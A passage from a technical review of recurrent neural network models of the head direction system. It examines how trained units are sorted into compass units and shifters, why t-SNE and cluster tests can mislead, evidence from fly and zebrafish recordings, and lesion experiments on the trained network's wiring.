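Non-negative activity probably matters, partly because opposite headings then need different units, which favours the single-peaked tuning of a compass. A unit whose activity can go negative can represent opposite headings with opposite signs, so two such units could in principle encode the sine and cosine of the heading. The threshold at zero also gives the network an easy way to make the effect of velocity depend on heading. A tanh unit can do this too, but only if its other inputs keep it out of the nearly linear middle of its curve, where inputs simply add.

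Nobody seems to have tested this on heading networks, but there is good evidence from other tasks that the activity function affects the solution. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, compared three activity functions, each with and without requiring every unit to be purely excitatory or purely inhibitory. They trained 100 networks for each of the six combinations, and all reached similar performance. One task required a network to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus and ignore the other. Networks whose activity could not be negative inhibited the units that represented the irrelevant feature, whereas tanh networks drove those units to the top of their range, where further input had no effect. When plotted by selectivity, most tanh units sat in one large central cluster with a few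 outliers, while units from the other networks spread continuously along several arms. Cueva and colleagues' rectified tanh is bounded between 0 and 1, so the closest of the three functions is the sigmoid, one of the two that cannot be negative.

The activity penalty, which favours low activity, may help explain the 12 silent units. Once a rectified unit's internal value is negative throughout every trial, small changes to its connections don't affect the error, so gradient descent gets no error signal that would reactivate it. Kononov, Tiselko and colleagues (2025), in *Population coding and self-organized ring attractors in recurrent neural networks*, also penalised activity but periodically reset the connections of silent units so that they could become active again. The silent units in Cueva and colleagues' network may therefore be a side effect of training, so we can't conclude from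 them that the task needs only 88 units.

The form of the velocity input has the clearest connection to shifters, because an additive input leaves the units to multiply velocity by heading themselves. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimalistic Representation Model for Head Direction System*, built the multiplication into the update rule instead. Their model represents a heading *x* as a list of unit activities **v**(*x*), and for a small turn *dx* the update is

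$$\mathbf{v}(x+dx)=\mathbf{v}(x)+B\,\mathbf{v}(x)\,dx$$

where *B* is a learned matrix. Training adjusts *B* and the activities together so that a single update gives the right result. Zhao and colleagues also required the activities to be non-negative and the sum of their squares to be constant. In a version with 100 units, all 100 developed a single, roughly bell-shaped peak at some heading.

The model cannot have shifters, because each unit's activity is defined as a function of heading alone. *B* replaces the shifters' connections. Training can therefore produce compass-like tuning without shifters if something else multiplies velocity by heading. But the model is not a complete alternative to Cueva and colleagues' network, because its errors built up over repeated updates. In one test, the errors stayed low over 20 steps only when the researchers repeatedly replaced the activity pattern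 with the nearest clean one. A ring attractor would make this correction through its own connections.

Kononov and colleagues kept the velocity input additive but changed how the network received it. Of their 800 units, 400 received velocity as a pattern of activity in which each unit preferred a different speed and direction. The other 400 had to represent position on a ring, which is mathematically the same as heading. After training, the position units could sustain a bump of activity for a long time without the velocity units, while activity in the velocity units alone died out quickly. This resembles the split between holding and updating, but Kononov and colleagues had assigned the units to the two groups in advance.

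They also trained a version without connections from the position units back to the velocity units. It still tracked position roughly, but its estimate drifted. Its velocity units received no information about position, so they could not have been shifters. The joint tuning that a fixed network needs must have arisen within the position units, which received the velocity signal and had a threshold at zero. At least rough tracking therefore doesn't require a group of shifters separate from the units that hold the bump, though the connections back seem to make the memory more stable.

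The targets could also influence the classes. Sine and cosine each rise and fall once around the circle, so weighted sums of broadly tuned units can produce them. *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes heading networks trained to reproduce the activity of simulated head direction cells, whose preferred headings are evenly spaced. If these simulated cells are narrowly tuned, the network's units need responses that vary more sharply with heading, because weighted sums of broad cosine curves can't produce a narrow peak. Such targets also train the network directly to produce compass-like responses, so in this respect Cueva and colleagues' sine and cosine targets are a fairer test of whether a compass emerges by itself.

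### A replication that sorted the units differently

Cai and colleagues came closest to a direct replication by training a network with the original code. Like the original, their network had 88 active and 12 silent units. Independent training runs would be unlikely to give exactly the same split, so Cai and colleagues may have reproduced Cueva and colleagues' original run, including its starting weights. If so, the result confirms that the code works but provides no new evidence about how often the classes appear.

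Cai and colleagues sorted units by the number of peaks in their heading tuning curves, rather than looking for compass units and shifters. They counted 77 units with a single peak and 11 with several. Units that carried more information about heading tended to be less correlated with angular velocity (*r* = −0.67). They then trained a separate network to estimate heading and velocity from each group's activity. The single-peaked units gave slightly better estimates of heading (a correlation with the true values of 0.99, against 0.96 for the multi-peaked units) but worse estimates of velocity (0.81 against 0.90).

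Purely heading-tuned units were uncommon, as 84% of the units showed some sensitivity to both heading and velocity. The compass class could still be large if many of these velocity effects were small, because the analysis covered 200,000 time steps and could detect very weak effects. The measure of velocity tuning took the stronger of two correlations, one for clockwise and one for counterclockwise turns. It therefore can't distinguish a shifter, which favours one direction, from a unit that becomes more active during fast turns in either direction.

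The 11 multi-peaked units complicate the compass-and-shifter account, in which each unit has one preferred heading and a place on a ring. Disabling them increased the heading error more than disabling 11 single-peaked units did. But the comparison is uneven, because the first test removed every multi-peaked unit, while the second left 66 single-peaked units that could compensate for the missing ones. Cai and colleagues concluded that the two groups differ more in degree than in kind.

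They also found single-peaked and multi-peaked neurons in mice, in the recordings by Peyrache and colleagues that Cueva and colleagues had used. Single-peaked neurons in the anterodorsal thalamus gave good estimates of heading (a correlation of 0.88) but very poor ones of angular velocity (0.10), which fits the earlier comparison with compass units. But in the postsubiculum, 64% of heading-tuned neurons also responded to angular velocity. How closely the network's compass units resemble an animal's head direction cells therefore depends on the brain region.

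Cai and colleagues found the same two groups in a smaller network of 64 units, which is some evidence that the groups don't depend on one particular set of starting weights. The different random seeds in their main analysis are weaker evidence, because they changed only the simulated turns given to a single trained network.

Studies with other learning rules have mostly started with the cell types in place. Vafidis and colleagues used a rule that changes each connection using signals available at the neuron, with visual landmarks providing the teaching signal. Their model began with 60 heading cells and 60 rotation cells, divided into left and right groups, and learning adjusted the connections among the heading cells and from the rotation cells to them. Yad and Nabila used Adam to train networks whose wiring and cell types came from the fly. The networks had to hold a heading, so the angular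 velocity input stayed at zero. These studies can show whether learning makes a given set of cell types work together, but not whether the cell types would emerge through learning.

None of these studies counted compass units and shifters across many networks trained from different starting weights, and no such count appears to have been published as of late 2026. Cueva and colleagues showed that training can produce both classes in a network without built-in cell types. It is still unknown how often this happens and how much the proportions vary when the turning speeds stay the same.

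## How units are sorted into classes, and how reliable the sorting is

Cueva and colleagues sorted the 88 active units of their network into compass units and two kinds of shifter by how each unit responded to heading and angular velocity. Sorting with cut-offs produces groups even when the units vary smoothly, so the labels alone can't show that the network contains separate classes.

### From activity to labels

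The researcher runs the trained network on many trials and records every unit's activity at each step, along with the true heading and angular velocity. The researcher first removes silent units, because they have no tuning to measure and would break the later embedding. The embedding uses correlations, which divide by the standard deviation of each unit's activity, and this is zero for a silent unit. Nearly silent units are also a problem because correlation ignores the size of a response, so a unit with tiny fluctuations counts as much as one that drives the whole network.

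The next step is to map each unit's activity over heading and velocity. Very fast turns were so rare in Cueva and colleagues' training conditions that the high-velocity edge of their map would stay almost empty without extra trials of such turns.

The choice of test trials also changes how strongly a unit seems to respond to velocity. If a unit received only the velocity signal and had the 250-millisecond time constant of Cueva and colleagues' network, its internal value would reach its full level during a long, steady turn. During the random turns used in training, the velocity changes faster than the unit could follow, so its average response to the current velocity would be only about a third as large. Recurrent connections would change this figure, but a cut-off for velocity sensitivity would still make sense only for a given set of test trials.

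A common way to measure heading tuning is to treat each heading bin as an arrow pointing in that direction, with a length equal to the unit's average activity there. Adding the arrows and dividing the length of the resulting arrow by the total activity gives 0 for a flat tuning curve and 1 for a unit that is active in a single bin. A curve shaped like 1 + cos θ scores 0.5. The direction of the resulting arrow is the preferred heading. This measure misses some tuned units. For example, a unit with two equal peaks on opposite sides of the circle scores 0 because the arrows cancel out.

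Cueva and colleagues measured a unit's velocity tuning as the slope of its activity against angular velocity at its preferred heading. For example, if the activity there is 0.3 during clockwise turns at 100°/s, 0.4 at rest and 0.5 during counterclockwise turns at 100°/s, the slope is 0.1 per 100°/s, or 25% of the resting activity.

The slope of activity against angular velocity has to be fitted to turns in both directions, because tuning peaks move during turns. If a unit's activity lags by 100 milliseconds, its peak moves by 40° at 400°/s. With cosine tuning, activity at the original preferred heading then falls to 77% of the peak. The drop is the same in both directions, so a line fitted to both has a slope of zero, as expected for a compass unit. Fitting only the counterclockwise turns would make the same unit look like a clockwise shifter.

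Finally, the researcher sets cut-offs. Units with strong heading tuning and a slope near zero count as compass units, and those with a large positive or negative slope count as shifters. Cueva and colleagues did not state numerical cut-offs.

### How cut-offs can create types

Suppose a network has 90 units, all tuned to heading, whose velocity slopes are spread evenly from −30% to +30% of resting activity per 100°/s. There are no types in this population, only a range. Cut-offs produce three types anyway:

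| Cut-off | CW shifters | Compass units | CCW shifters | Average slope of CCW shifters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±6% | 36 | 18 | 36 | +18% |
| ±10% | 30 | 30 | 30 | +20% |
| ±20% | 15 | 60 | 15 | +25% |

With the cut-off at ±10%, the average tuning maps of the three groups would look like textbook cell types, with slopes of −20%, 0 and +20%. But a unit with a slope of 10.1% would share a label with a unit at 30% and not with one at 9.9%. Moving the cut-off from 10% to 20% would also double the number of units classed as compass units.

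Cueva and colleagues avoided part of this problem by plotting a separate map for every unit, so averaging could not hide intermediate units. They also plotted histograms of the slopes, which should show any gap between classes. However, they used the histograms to compare networks trained at different turning speeds and reported no statistical test for a gap.

### The embedding

Their other evidence for three classes was a three-dimensional t-SNE embedding, computed using one minus the correlation of two units' activity as the distance between them. The units formed a ring when viewed from one angle and separated by velocity preference when viewed from another.

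The ring follows from heading tuning. Suppose each unit's activity, relative to a baseline, is cos(θ − φ), where φ is its preferred heading, and the agent spends equal time facing every direction. The correlation between two units is then the cosine of the difference between their preferred headings, so

$$d = 1-\cos\Delta\varphi$$

If two units have cosine tuning and their preferred headings differ by Δφ, the distance between them is 1 − cos Δφ. This is 0 for units with the same preferred heading, 1 for units whose preferences are 90° apart, and 2 for units with opposite preferences. It is also half the squared straight-line distance between two points separated by an angle Δφ on a circle of radius 1. Any population whose preferred headings cover the circle will therefore form a ring, whether the tuning curves come from a trained network, a rat or a list of cosines. Narrower tuning curves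 change the distances, but the distances still depend only on Δφ.

Adding velocity to the calculation shows what else the embedding could reveal. Let the activity be (1 + *s*ω)cos(θ − φ), where *s* is the unit's velocity sensitivity, positive for counterclockwise shifters, negative for clockwise shifters and zero for compass units. If velocity averages zero, has a standard deviation of σ and doesn't depend on heading, the distance becomes

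$$d = 1-\cos\Delta\varphi\,\cos\Delta\psi,\qquad \psi=\arctan(s\sigma)$$

Velocity sensitivity acts as a second angle, ψ. The shifters in the earlier two-population example have *s* = ±0.25 seconds, and σ is about 2 radians per second at the turning speeds of the main training run, so their ψ is ±27°. A compass unit and a shifter with the same preferred heading are only 0.11 apart, as close as two compass units with preferred headings 27° apart. A clockwise and a counterclockwise shifter with the same preferred heading are only 0.4 apart, compared with 2 for opposite headings. This is why the ring is the most prominent feature of the picture and the velocity preference is visible only from a particular angle.

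If velocity sensitivity varies smoothly across the population, the points form a continuous band, with clockwise shifters along one edge, counterclockwise shifters along the other and compass units in the middle. Colouring the points by class would still produce three stripes, because the classes and the positions come from the same responses, so the stripes would be evidence of separate classes only if there were gaps between them.

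Unfortunately, t-SNE is unreliable about empty space. It first converts the distances from each point *i* into similarities:

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here σ*ᵢ* is the width of the neighbourhood around point *i*. The algorithm adjusts it so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a number called the perplexity, which the researcher chooses. The algorithm then places the points in two or three dimensions, calculates their similarities there with a different formula, and moves the points until these similarities match the original ones as closely as it can make them. Because the neighbourhood widths vary from point to point, the picture preserves which points are neighbours much better than how far apart they are.

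Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a perfectly clustered t-SNE plot can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. Adding the same constant to every squared distance between data points doesn't change which plots t-SNE can produce. Adding a large constant therefore turns data with well-separated clusters into an "impostor" dataset with almost no separation but the same possible plots. They did this with measurements of gene activity in 2,638 cells, and the t-SNE plots of the original and impostor data were practically indistinguishable.

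Noise in a network could have the same effect. Suppose independent noise makes up 90% of the variance of each unit's activity, so that all the correlations shrink to a tenth of their original values. Distances that ran from 0 to 2 now run from 0.9 to 1.1. But each new distance is 0.9 plus a tenth of the old one, so if the algorithm treats them as squared distances, it can produce the same picture as before, with the same apparent gaps.

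The separation in Cueva and colleagues' plot is still some evidence that the classes are distinct. Other researchers have proved that t-SNE shows clusters when the data contain round, well-separated ones. The worst failures that Bergam and colleagues describe involve data in which all the points are almost equally far apart, whereas heading-tuned units differ mainly along a few dimensions. But the proofs don't cover compass and shifter classes, because each class would form a ring close to the others rather than a round cluster.

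### Testing for separate groups

Standard cluster scores also have trouble with rings. The silhouette score, for example, compares a point's average distance *a* to its own group with its average distance *b* to the nearest other group:

$$S=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The silhouette score approaches 1 for tight, distant clusters. Suppose a network has three perfectly distinct classes of 30 units, and the preferred headings in each are evenly spaced around the circle. With the distance defined above, a unit's average distance to another class is exactly 1, because similar and opposite headings balance out. Its average distance to the rest of its own class is slightly more than 1, because that average leaves out the unit itself, which is at distance 0. The score is therefore about −0.03, which would normally mean that there are no clusters.

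Describing each unit by its velocity slope alone, without its preferred heading, is therefore a better way to look for classes. A histogram of the slopes with three peaks and few units between them would support the compass-and-shifter account. The dip test checks for more than one peak by measuring how far the data depart from the closest single-peaked distribution. A negative result wouldn't rule out classes, because two equally large, bell-shaped groups with the same spread produce two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. With only 88 units, the test could also miss a shallow dip between peaks.

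Another approach is to fit the slopes with a mixture model, which describes their distribution as a sum of bell curves, and see how many curves the data justify. That number may not match the number of types. With enough units, even an evenly spread population needs several curves, because no single bell curve is flat. In *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards*, Hocker, Brody and colleagues (2021) used the gap statistic, which compares how tightly points gather around their cluster centres with how tightly structureless data would. They found five clusters among neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region involved in choices.

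Tests like this depend on the comparison data. Tolmachev and Engel made control networks from trained ones by randomly permuting the weights of the inputs to each unit and the weights of its recurrent outputs, but kept each unit's connection to itself. In a heading network, this shuffling would probably destroy the memory of heading, so the control units would have no heading tuning to sort. A more demanding comparison would keep the heading tuning and remove only the gaps in velocity sensitivity.

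Neuroscientists have developed a test of this kind because many brain areas contain neurons with mixed responses. *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making* (Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland, 2014) used recordings from the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions based on sights and sounds. The test, called PAIRS, summarises each neuron's response as a direction in a low-dimensional space and measures the angles between each neuron's direction and those of its nearest neighbours. If neurons fall into types, these angles should be smaller than in random data. Raposo and colleagues found no evidence of types, as different response features seemed to be randomly distributed across the neurons.

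*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* reached the opposite result with the same test in another region. It expressed the result as an index,

$$\text{PAIRS}=\frac{\theta_{\text{random}}-\theta_{\text{data}}}{\theta_{\text{random}}}$$

where each θ is the median angle between neighbours. The index is 0 if neighbours are no closer than in random data and 1 if they respond identically. For 2,380 cells, whose responses the analysis reduced to eight dimensions, it was between 0.67 and 0.70, whether the analysis used two neighbours per cell or as many as 39.

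The random data for this index were simple Gaussian noise, so it can give a false positive when responses vary much more along some dimensions than others. Neurons then concentrate along the same few directions even without types. Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, used a version of the test called ePAIRS, which gives the random data the same variance structure as the recordings. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* also uses ePAIRS. It draws simulated neurons from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the neurons' responses, then compares the angles to each neuron's three nearest neighbours in the two sets. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* first reduced the responses to 26 dimensions, which kept 98% of the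 variance.

Hirokawa and colleagues found distinct response types in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats. They also had some anatomical evidence, since neurons that send their output to the striatum, a deeper brain region, carried one particular variable, the overall value of an option. But types may be unusual in the cortex. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied a consistent analysis to recordings from many cortical regions. Across the cortex as a whole, neurons fell into categories that followed the anatomy, but within single regions, categories were rare and appeared only in primary sensory areas. Researchers therefore can't assume that a population of neurons has types just because it does something complicated.

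Applying these tests to heading networks takes care. *Laminar differences in decision-related neural activity in dorsal premotor cortex* ran PAIRS on only the two dimensions that captured the most variation. For cosine-tuned heading units, these dimensions are the cosine and sine of heading, and a unit's direction in them is its preferred heading. The test would therefore measure whether preferred headings are evenly spread, not whether the units divide into compass units and shifters. If 88 preferred headings were perfectly spaced, each would be 4.1° from its nearest neighbour, compared with an average of about 2° for random headings, so the test would find the units more spread out than expected by chance.

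Using more dimensions causes the opposite problem: the test could report clusters where tuning varies continuously. In the cosine model above, each unit's response is a mixture of cos θ, sin θ, ω cos θ and ω sin θ. The units differ only in preferred heading and velocity sensitivity, so their directions lie on a curved surface. The simulated neurons in ePAIRS aren't confined to that surface. For example, they can prefer one heading at rest and have their strongest velocity effect at another. Because they spread into the extra space, simulated neighbours would be farther apart than neighbours in the network, even if the network's velocity sensitivity varied smoothly. To avoid this, the simulated units should have the same kind of joint tuning as the real ones, with velocity sensitivities drawn from a smooth, single-peaked distribution.

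Researchers can also check whether a finding depends on the classes at all. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first assigned each neuron a single decision variable and found that different layers of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex represent different variables. They then let each neuron encode several variables, and the layers still differed. A study of a heading network could likewise replace the class labels with each unit's velocity slope and check whether its conclusions still hold.

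### Sorting cells whose identity is known

The fruit fly makes it possible to check the labels themselves, because its compass neurons (EPG) and its left and right shifter neurons (PEN) are anatomically separate. Mei and colleagues took advantage of this in July 2026. They described the activity of each cell with a linear regression:

$$\text{activity}=\beta_{|\omega|}\,|\omega|+\beta_{\omega}\,\omega+\beta_{\theta}\cos\Delta\theta+c_0+\varepsilon$$

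The first term measures the effect of turning speed regardless of direction, and the second measures a preference for one direction. In the third, Δθ is the difference between the cell's preferred heading and the current heading estimated from all the heading cells. The constant *c*₀ is baseline activity, and ε is noise. A cell with a significantly positive β*ω* goes into the counterclockwise ring, and one with a significantly negative β*ω* goes into the clockwise ring. Every other cell goes into the "symmetric" ring, which corresponds to the compass units.

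Speed and direction need separate terms because a cell can respond to both. If β|*ω*| is 0.3 and β*ω* is 0.1, turning at one unit of speed raises activity by 0.4 counterclockwise and by 0.2 clockwise. The cell becomes more active during any turn, but it still counts as a counterclockwise shifter because β*ω* is positive.

The method can sort cells one at a time because the two shifter rings mirror each other. During a counterclockwise turn, the rings differ in average activity by the same amount as the counterclockwise ring's own average activity differs between counterclockwise and clockwise turns at the same speed. A researcher can therefore identify a cell's ring by comparing its activity in the two turn directions, without knowing which other cells are in that ring.

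Mei and colleagues tried the regression on existing recordings from 14 flies, which covered 448 image regions: 224 with EPG neurons and 112 with each of the two kinds of PEN neuron. They sorted the regions by activity alone and then compared the labels with the anatomy.

| Assigned ring | Correct assignments | Chance | Flies with at least one such assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 78.7% | 25% | 13 |
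| Counterclockwise | 81.6% | 25% | 12 |
| Symmetric | 69.9% | 50% | 14 |

All three results were significantly better than chance. The paper gives the same 95% confidence interval, 57.2% to 97.3%, for all three rings, which is probably a copying error. About four in five shifter labels were correct, which is good for a method that uses only activity.

The symmetric label was much less informative, at only 20 percentage points better than chance. It is also the default for any cell whose data don't show a directional preference. The percentages give a rough idea of how many shifters were labeled symmetric. If they held for all 448 regions pooled, the symmetric group would need to contain about 270 to 320 regions to account for all the EPG neurons, and it would then include 36% to 43% of the PEN regions.

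More data would also change the labels. Mei and colleagues corrected their significance threshold for the number of comparisons. With one test per cell, the correction for their zebrafish data would require β*ω* to be about 4.2 standard errors from zero. A cell with a weak preference, at 3 standard errors, would count as symmetric. Four times as much data would halve the standard error, and the same cell would count as a shifter. Researchers can collect almost unlimited data from a trained network, so nearly every unit would eventually show a significant preference and the compass class would almost disappear. For artificial units, the cut-off has to be based on effect size rather than statistical significance.

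### Two hidden rings in the zebrafish

The zebrafish compass is in the anterior hindbrain, where researchers had seen only a single ring of heading cells. Mei and colleagues analysed existing recordings of 2,194 of these cells in 27 young fish. The fish could move their tails but not their heads, and the team estimated intended turns from the tail movements. They smoothed these estimates over about three seconds to match the cells' slow fluorescent signal.

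The regression assigned 33.7% of the cells to the clockwise ring, 33.1% to the counterclockwise ring, and the remaining cells, about a third, to the symmetric ring. A single ring whose connections change with velocity should have almost no cells that prefer one direction, so Mei and colleagues concluded that two shifter rings are hidden among the other cells.

Their mathematics explains how the rings could have escaped notice. Let *z* be the difference between the activity that the two shifter rings receive through the network's connections. If connections within a ring are the same as those between the rings, *z* follows

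$$\tau\frac{dz}{dt}=-z$$

and shrinks to zero whatever the animal does. The two rings then carry bumps at the same position, even during a turn. They differ only in the velocity signal that each receives directly, so velocity tuning is the only way to tell them apart. The recordings fit this account, because the overall bump didn't get wider during turns, as it would if separate bumps had drifted apart.

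The roughly equal numbers of clockwise and counterclockwise cells are weaker evidence for three separate rings. Velocity preferences spread evenly around zero would also give equal numbers, and in the 90-unit example above, a ±10% cut-off split such a population into exact thirds. Mei and colleagues did not report a test for gaps in the distribution of β*ω*. Their results favour a mechanism that uses jointly tuned cells, but those cells could form a continuous range.

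Anatomy provides some evidence that the groups are separate. Clockwise cells were on average 23 micrometres further to the right than counterclockwise cells, and the two groups tended to prefer different halves of the circle of headings. The sorting did not use position, so the difference in position is a useful check. But nearby neurons outside the compass had similar velocity preferences, and Mei and colleagues could not rule out that some fluorescence from these neurons leaked into the measurements of heading cells. Leakage could produce both the apparent velocity tuning and the difference between left and right.

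The recordings also showed a pattern that classical shifter models hadn't predicted. Activity was lowest when the animal was still and rose with turning speed in either direction, which gives a V-shaped curve when plotted against angular velocity. In the zebrafish, 2,053 of the 2,194 cells (94%) became more active with speed, and so did almost all the PEN regions in the fly. For cells in the shifter rings, the V leaned to one side. Classical models, in which one ring's activity falls as the other's rises, don't produce this shape. Mei and colleagues allowed for it by writing the velocity signal to the counterclockwise ring as

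$$b(\omega)=g(|\omega|)+k\omega$$

and using *b*(−ω) for the clockwise ring. The function *g* can have almost any shape because it is the same for both rings and cancels out of the difference between their inputs, which is always 2*k*ω.

They suggest that the V-shaped curve comes from adaptation, in which a neuron responds less the longer it stays active. During slow turns, the bump stays on the same cells for longer, so their activity fades. The units in Cueva and colleagues' network do not adapt, so a V-shaped curve there would need a different explanation.

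Mei and colleagues acknowledge that a more elaborate single-ring model could also explain the tuning, if the velocity signal changed the cells' activity as well as their connections. The cells' turn preferences would then be a side effect with no role in moving the bump. They propose mapping the connections to tell the two models apart, because in a shifter network, cells that prefer opposite turns should have connections skewed in opposite directions.

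## Wiring and lesions inside the trained network

Cueva and colleagues also examined the connections between units in their trained network, and cut some of those connections to see what the network would lose. Both analyses go beyond tuning to test whether the units labelled compass units and shifters do what their names suggest.

### Connections between the classes

Cueva and colleagues sorted the 88 active units by class, then by preferred heading within each class, and plotted the strength of every connection. The connections to the compass units depended on the difference between the two units' preferred headings:

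| Sending unit | Excites compass units that prefer | Inhibits compass units that prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Compass unit | similar headings | opposite headings |
| CCW shifter | headings slightly counterclockwise of its own | headings clockwise of its own |
| CW shifter | headings slightly clockwise of its own | headings counterclockwise of its own |

The connections among compass units are those of a ring attractor, and the shifters have the angular offset that the two-population mechanism needs.

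The offset can explain why shifters inhibit compass units behind the bump. A shifter whose output follows a cosine peaking 45° ahead of its preferred heading excites compass units from 45° behind that heading to 135° ahead of it and inhibits the rest. With a 90° offset, it excites the whole leading side and inhibits the whole trailing side. Slow units need large offsets to follow fast turns, so this pattern is unsurprising in a network with a 250-millisecond time constant.

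The wiring shows that the jointly tuned units send their output in the right direction to move the bump, which their tuning could not show. But the class averages could hide a continuous range, just as average tuning maps could. If the skew of a unit's outgoing connections increased smoothly with its velocity sensitivity, the average for the compass units would still look symmetrical, because small skews in opposite directions would cancel. Plotting each unit's skew against its velocity sensitivity would show whether the units form three clumps or a continuous line. Cueva and colleagues showed the individual connections and the spread around each average, but did not report this comparison.

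### Lesions at a constant heading

For the lesions, Cueva and colleagues zeroed all the connections from one class to the network's units for part of a trial. They began with trials in which the agent stayed still, so the network only had to hold the agent's heading.

Cutting the connections from the compass units destroyed the bump in all three classes. Activity spread diffusely through a large proportion of the units, and the network's heading estimate became inaccurate. This is expected from the wiring, because the compass units normally excite units near the current heading and inhibit units that prefer other headings.

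When the connections were restored, a bump formed again without any external input, so the network can generate a bump by itself. The new bump did not necessarily represent the correct heading, however. The network receives the starting heading only at the beginning of a trial, so a new bump could form in the right place only if the diffuse activity preserved some trace of the old bump's position.

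Cutting the connections from the clockwise shifters made all three bumps drift counterclockwise, and the outputs indicated a turn that wasn't happening. Cutting those from the counterclockwise shifters caused a clockwise drift. Both shifter classes must therefore be active when the agent is still, pushing the bump in opposite directions with equal strength. In this respect, the trained network resembles the balanced design rather than Skaggs and colleagues' version.

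When Cueva and colleagues cut the connections from both shifter classes, the bump stayed in place. The two opposing pushes disappeared together, and the compass units sustained it through their own connections. This rules out the design with two shifter rings and no compass population, in which the same lesion would remove all the connections that sustain the bump.

### Lesions during turns

The same reasoning predicts how the bump moves during a turn. Suppose the compass units keep the bump at a fixed height and each shifter class pushes it in its own direction, in proportion to the class's activity. With the numbers from the earlier two-population example, the bump moves at 115°/s times the difference between the two classes' activities, both of which are 1 at rest.

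| Agent's turn | CCW shifters | CW shifters | Bump speed, intact | Bump speed without CW shifters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 115°/s CCW |
| 46°/s CCW | 1.2 | 0.8 | 46°/s CCW | 138°/s CCW |
| 46°/s CW | 0.8 | 1.2 | 46°/s CW | 92°/s CCW |
| 229°/s CCW | 2.0 | 0 | 229°/s CCW | 229°/s CCW |
| 229°/s CW | 0 | 2.0 | 229°/s CW | 0 |

Without clockwise shifters, the bump should move too fast during slow counterclockwise turns because nothing opposes its motion. During clockwise turns, it should stall or even move the wrong way.

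Cueva and colleagues tested each lesion during one clockwise and one counterclockwise turn at constant speed. Cutting the connections from the clockwise shifters severely impaired clockwise rotation and made counterclockwise rotation faster. Cutting those from the counterclockwise shifters had the opposite effect, impairing counterclockwise rotation. The clockwise shifters were therefore slowing the bump during counterclockwise turns, even though their activity was low. If they had been completely silent, as in the fourth row of the table, cutting their connections would have changed nothing.

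Cueva and colleagues did not report cutting both shifter classes during a turn, which would test whether the shifters do all of the updating. If they do, the bump should stay still while the agent turns. If the bump still moved slowly, some units labelled as compass units would also be helping to update it.

### What deleting a whole class can show

Cueva and colleagues concluded that the lesions support a division into separate modules for maintaining and updating the heading. The lesions are good evidence that these two functions depend on different units, but the paper reports no random lesions of the same size, no graded lesions and no lesions in networks trained from other seeds.

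Random lesions matter most as a control for the compass result, because removing enough units of any kind could make the bump collapse. In a simple linear ring whose feedback exactly replaces the activity that leaks away, silencing 30% of the units at random would leave only 70% of the feedback. With a 250-millisecond time constant, the bump would then fade to about a third of its height in 0.83 seconds (0.25/0.3). Units with a limited range of activity could compensate for some of this loss. Lesioning both shifter classes is a partial control because it left the bump intact, but Cueva and colleagues did not state how many units each class contained.

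The drift results depend less on the random-lesion control. A random lesion would usually remove similar numbers of clockwise and counterclockwise shifters, so it would not cause drift in a consistent direction. Removing one class causes drift in one direction and removing the other causes drift in the opposite direction, which is hard to explain unless the two classes push the bump in opposite directions.

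Setting a class's connections to zero removes its average input to the other units as well as any information it carries about heading. The remaining units could then fail because they receive too much or too little background input. A gentler lesion would replace the output of each unit in the class with its average over all headings, which would remove the heading information but keep the average input.

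Even with all these controls, deleting a whole class would not show that the class has a natural boundary. The 90 units described earlier, with velocity slopes spread evenly from −30% to +30%, could each push the resting bump in proportion to their slope. The pushes would cancel, and the bump would stay still. Removing the 30 units with slopes below −10% would leave a counterclockwise push, removing the 30 above +10% would leave a clockwise one, and removing both sets would leave none. If the units with slopes nearest zero also provided most of the excitation that sustains the bump, removing them would destroy it, but removing all the others would not. This population would produce the same pattern of results as Cueva and colleagues' network, even though it has no separate classes.

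The choice of cut-off would affect only the size of the drift. With a cut-off of ±20% instead of ±10%, the lesion would remove half as many units from one side but still cause 62.5% as much drift, because the units with the steepest slopes have the largest effect.

A graded lesion could test whether the shifters are a distinct class or part of a continuous population. The researcher would silence units one at a time, starting with the strongest clockwise preference, and measure how much drift each silenced unit adds. If the shifters are a distinct class, each one should add substantial drift until none are left, after which the added drift should suddenly drop to almost nothing. If the population is continuous, the added drift should shrink steadily.

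### Comparison with the fly's wiring

Cueva and colleagues compared the network's connections with what biologists then knew about the fly's compass circuit. In both, the two shifter populations send their output to compass cells with angular offsets in opposite directions. They also noted that each of the network's shifters excites many compass units, whereas earlier anatomical work had described the fly's connections from PEN to EPG neurons as one-to-one.

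Later wiring maps of the fly confirmed the offset and added detail. In *The neuroanatomical ultrastructure and function of a biological ring attractor*, Turner-Evans, Jensen and colleagues (2020) traced connections through electron microscope images and found that PEN_a neurons, one of the two PEN types, connect most strongly to EPG neurons displaced around the ring. They also found direct connections from EPG neurons to PEN_a neurons. *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, an earlier study that stimulated one cell type while recording from another, had suggested that EPG neurons might instead reach PEN_a neurons through Δ7 neurons, which spread signals across the circuit. In the more complete map in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, each PEN_a neuron's branches cover two of the 16 EPG wedges, or 45° of the ring. "One-to-one"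 was therefore a slight simplification, but the fly's connections are still more local than the trained network's. One possible reason is that Cueva and colleagues' training penalised activity but not connections, so training did not favour sparse wiring.

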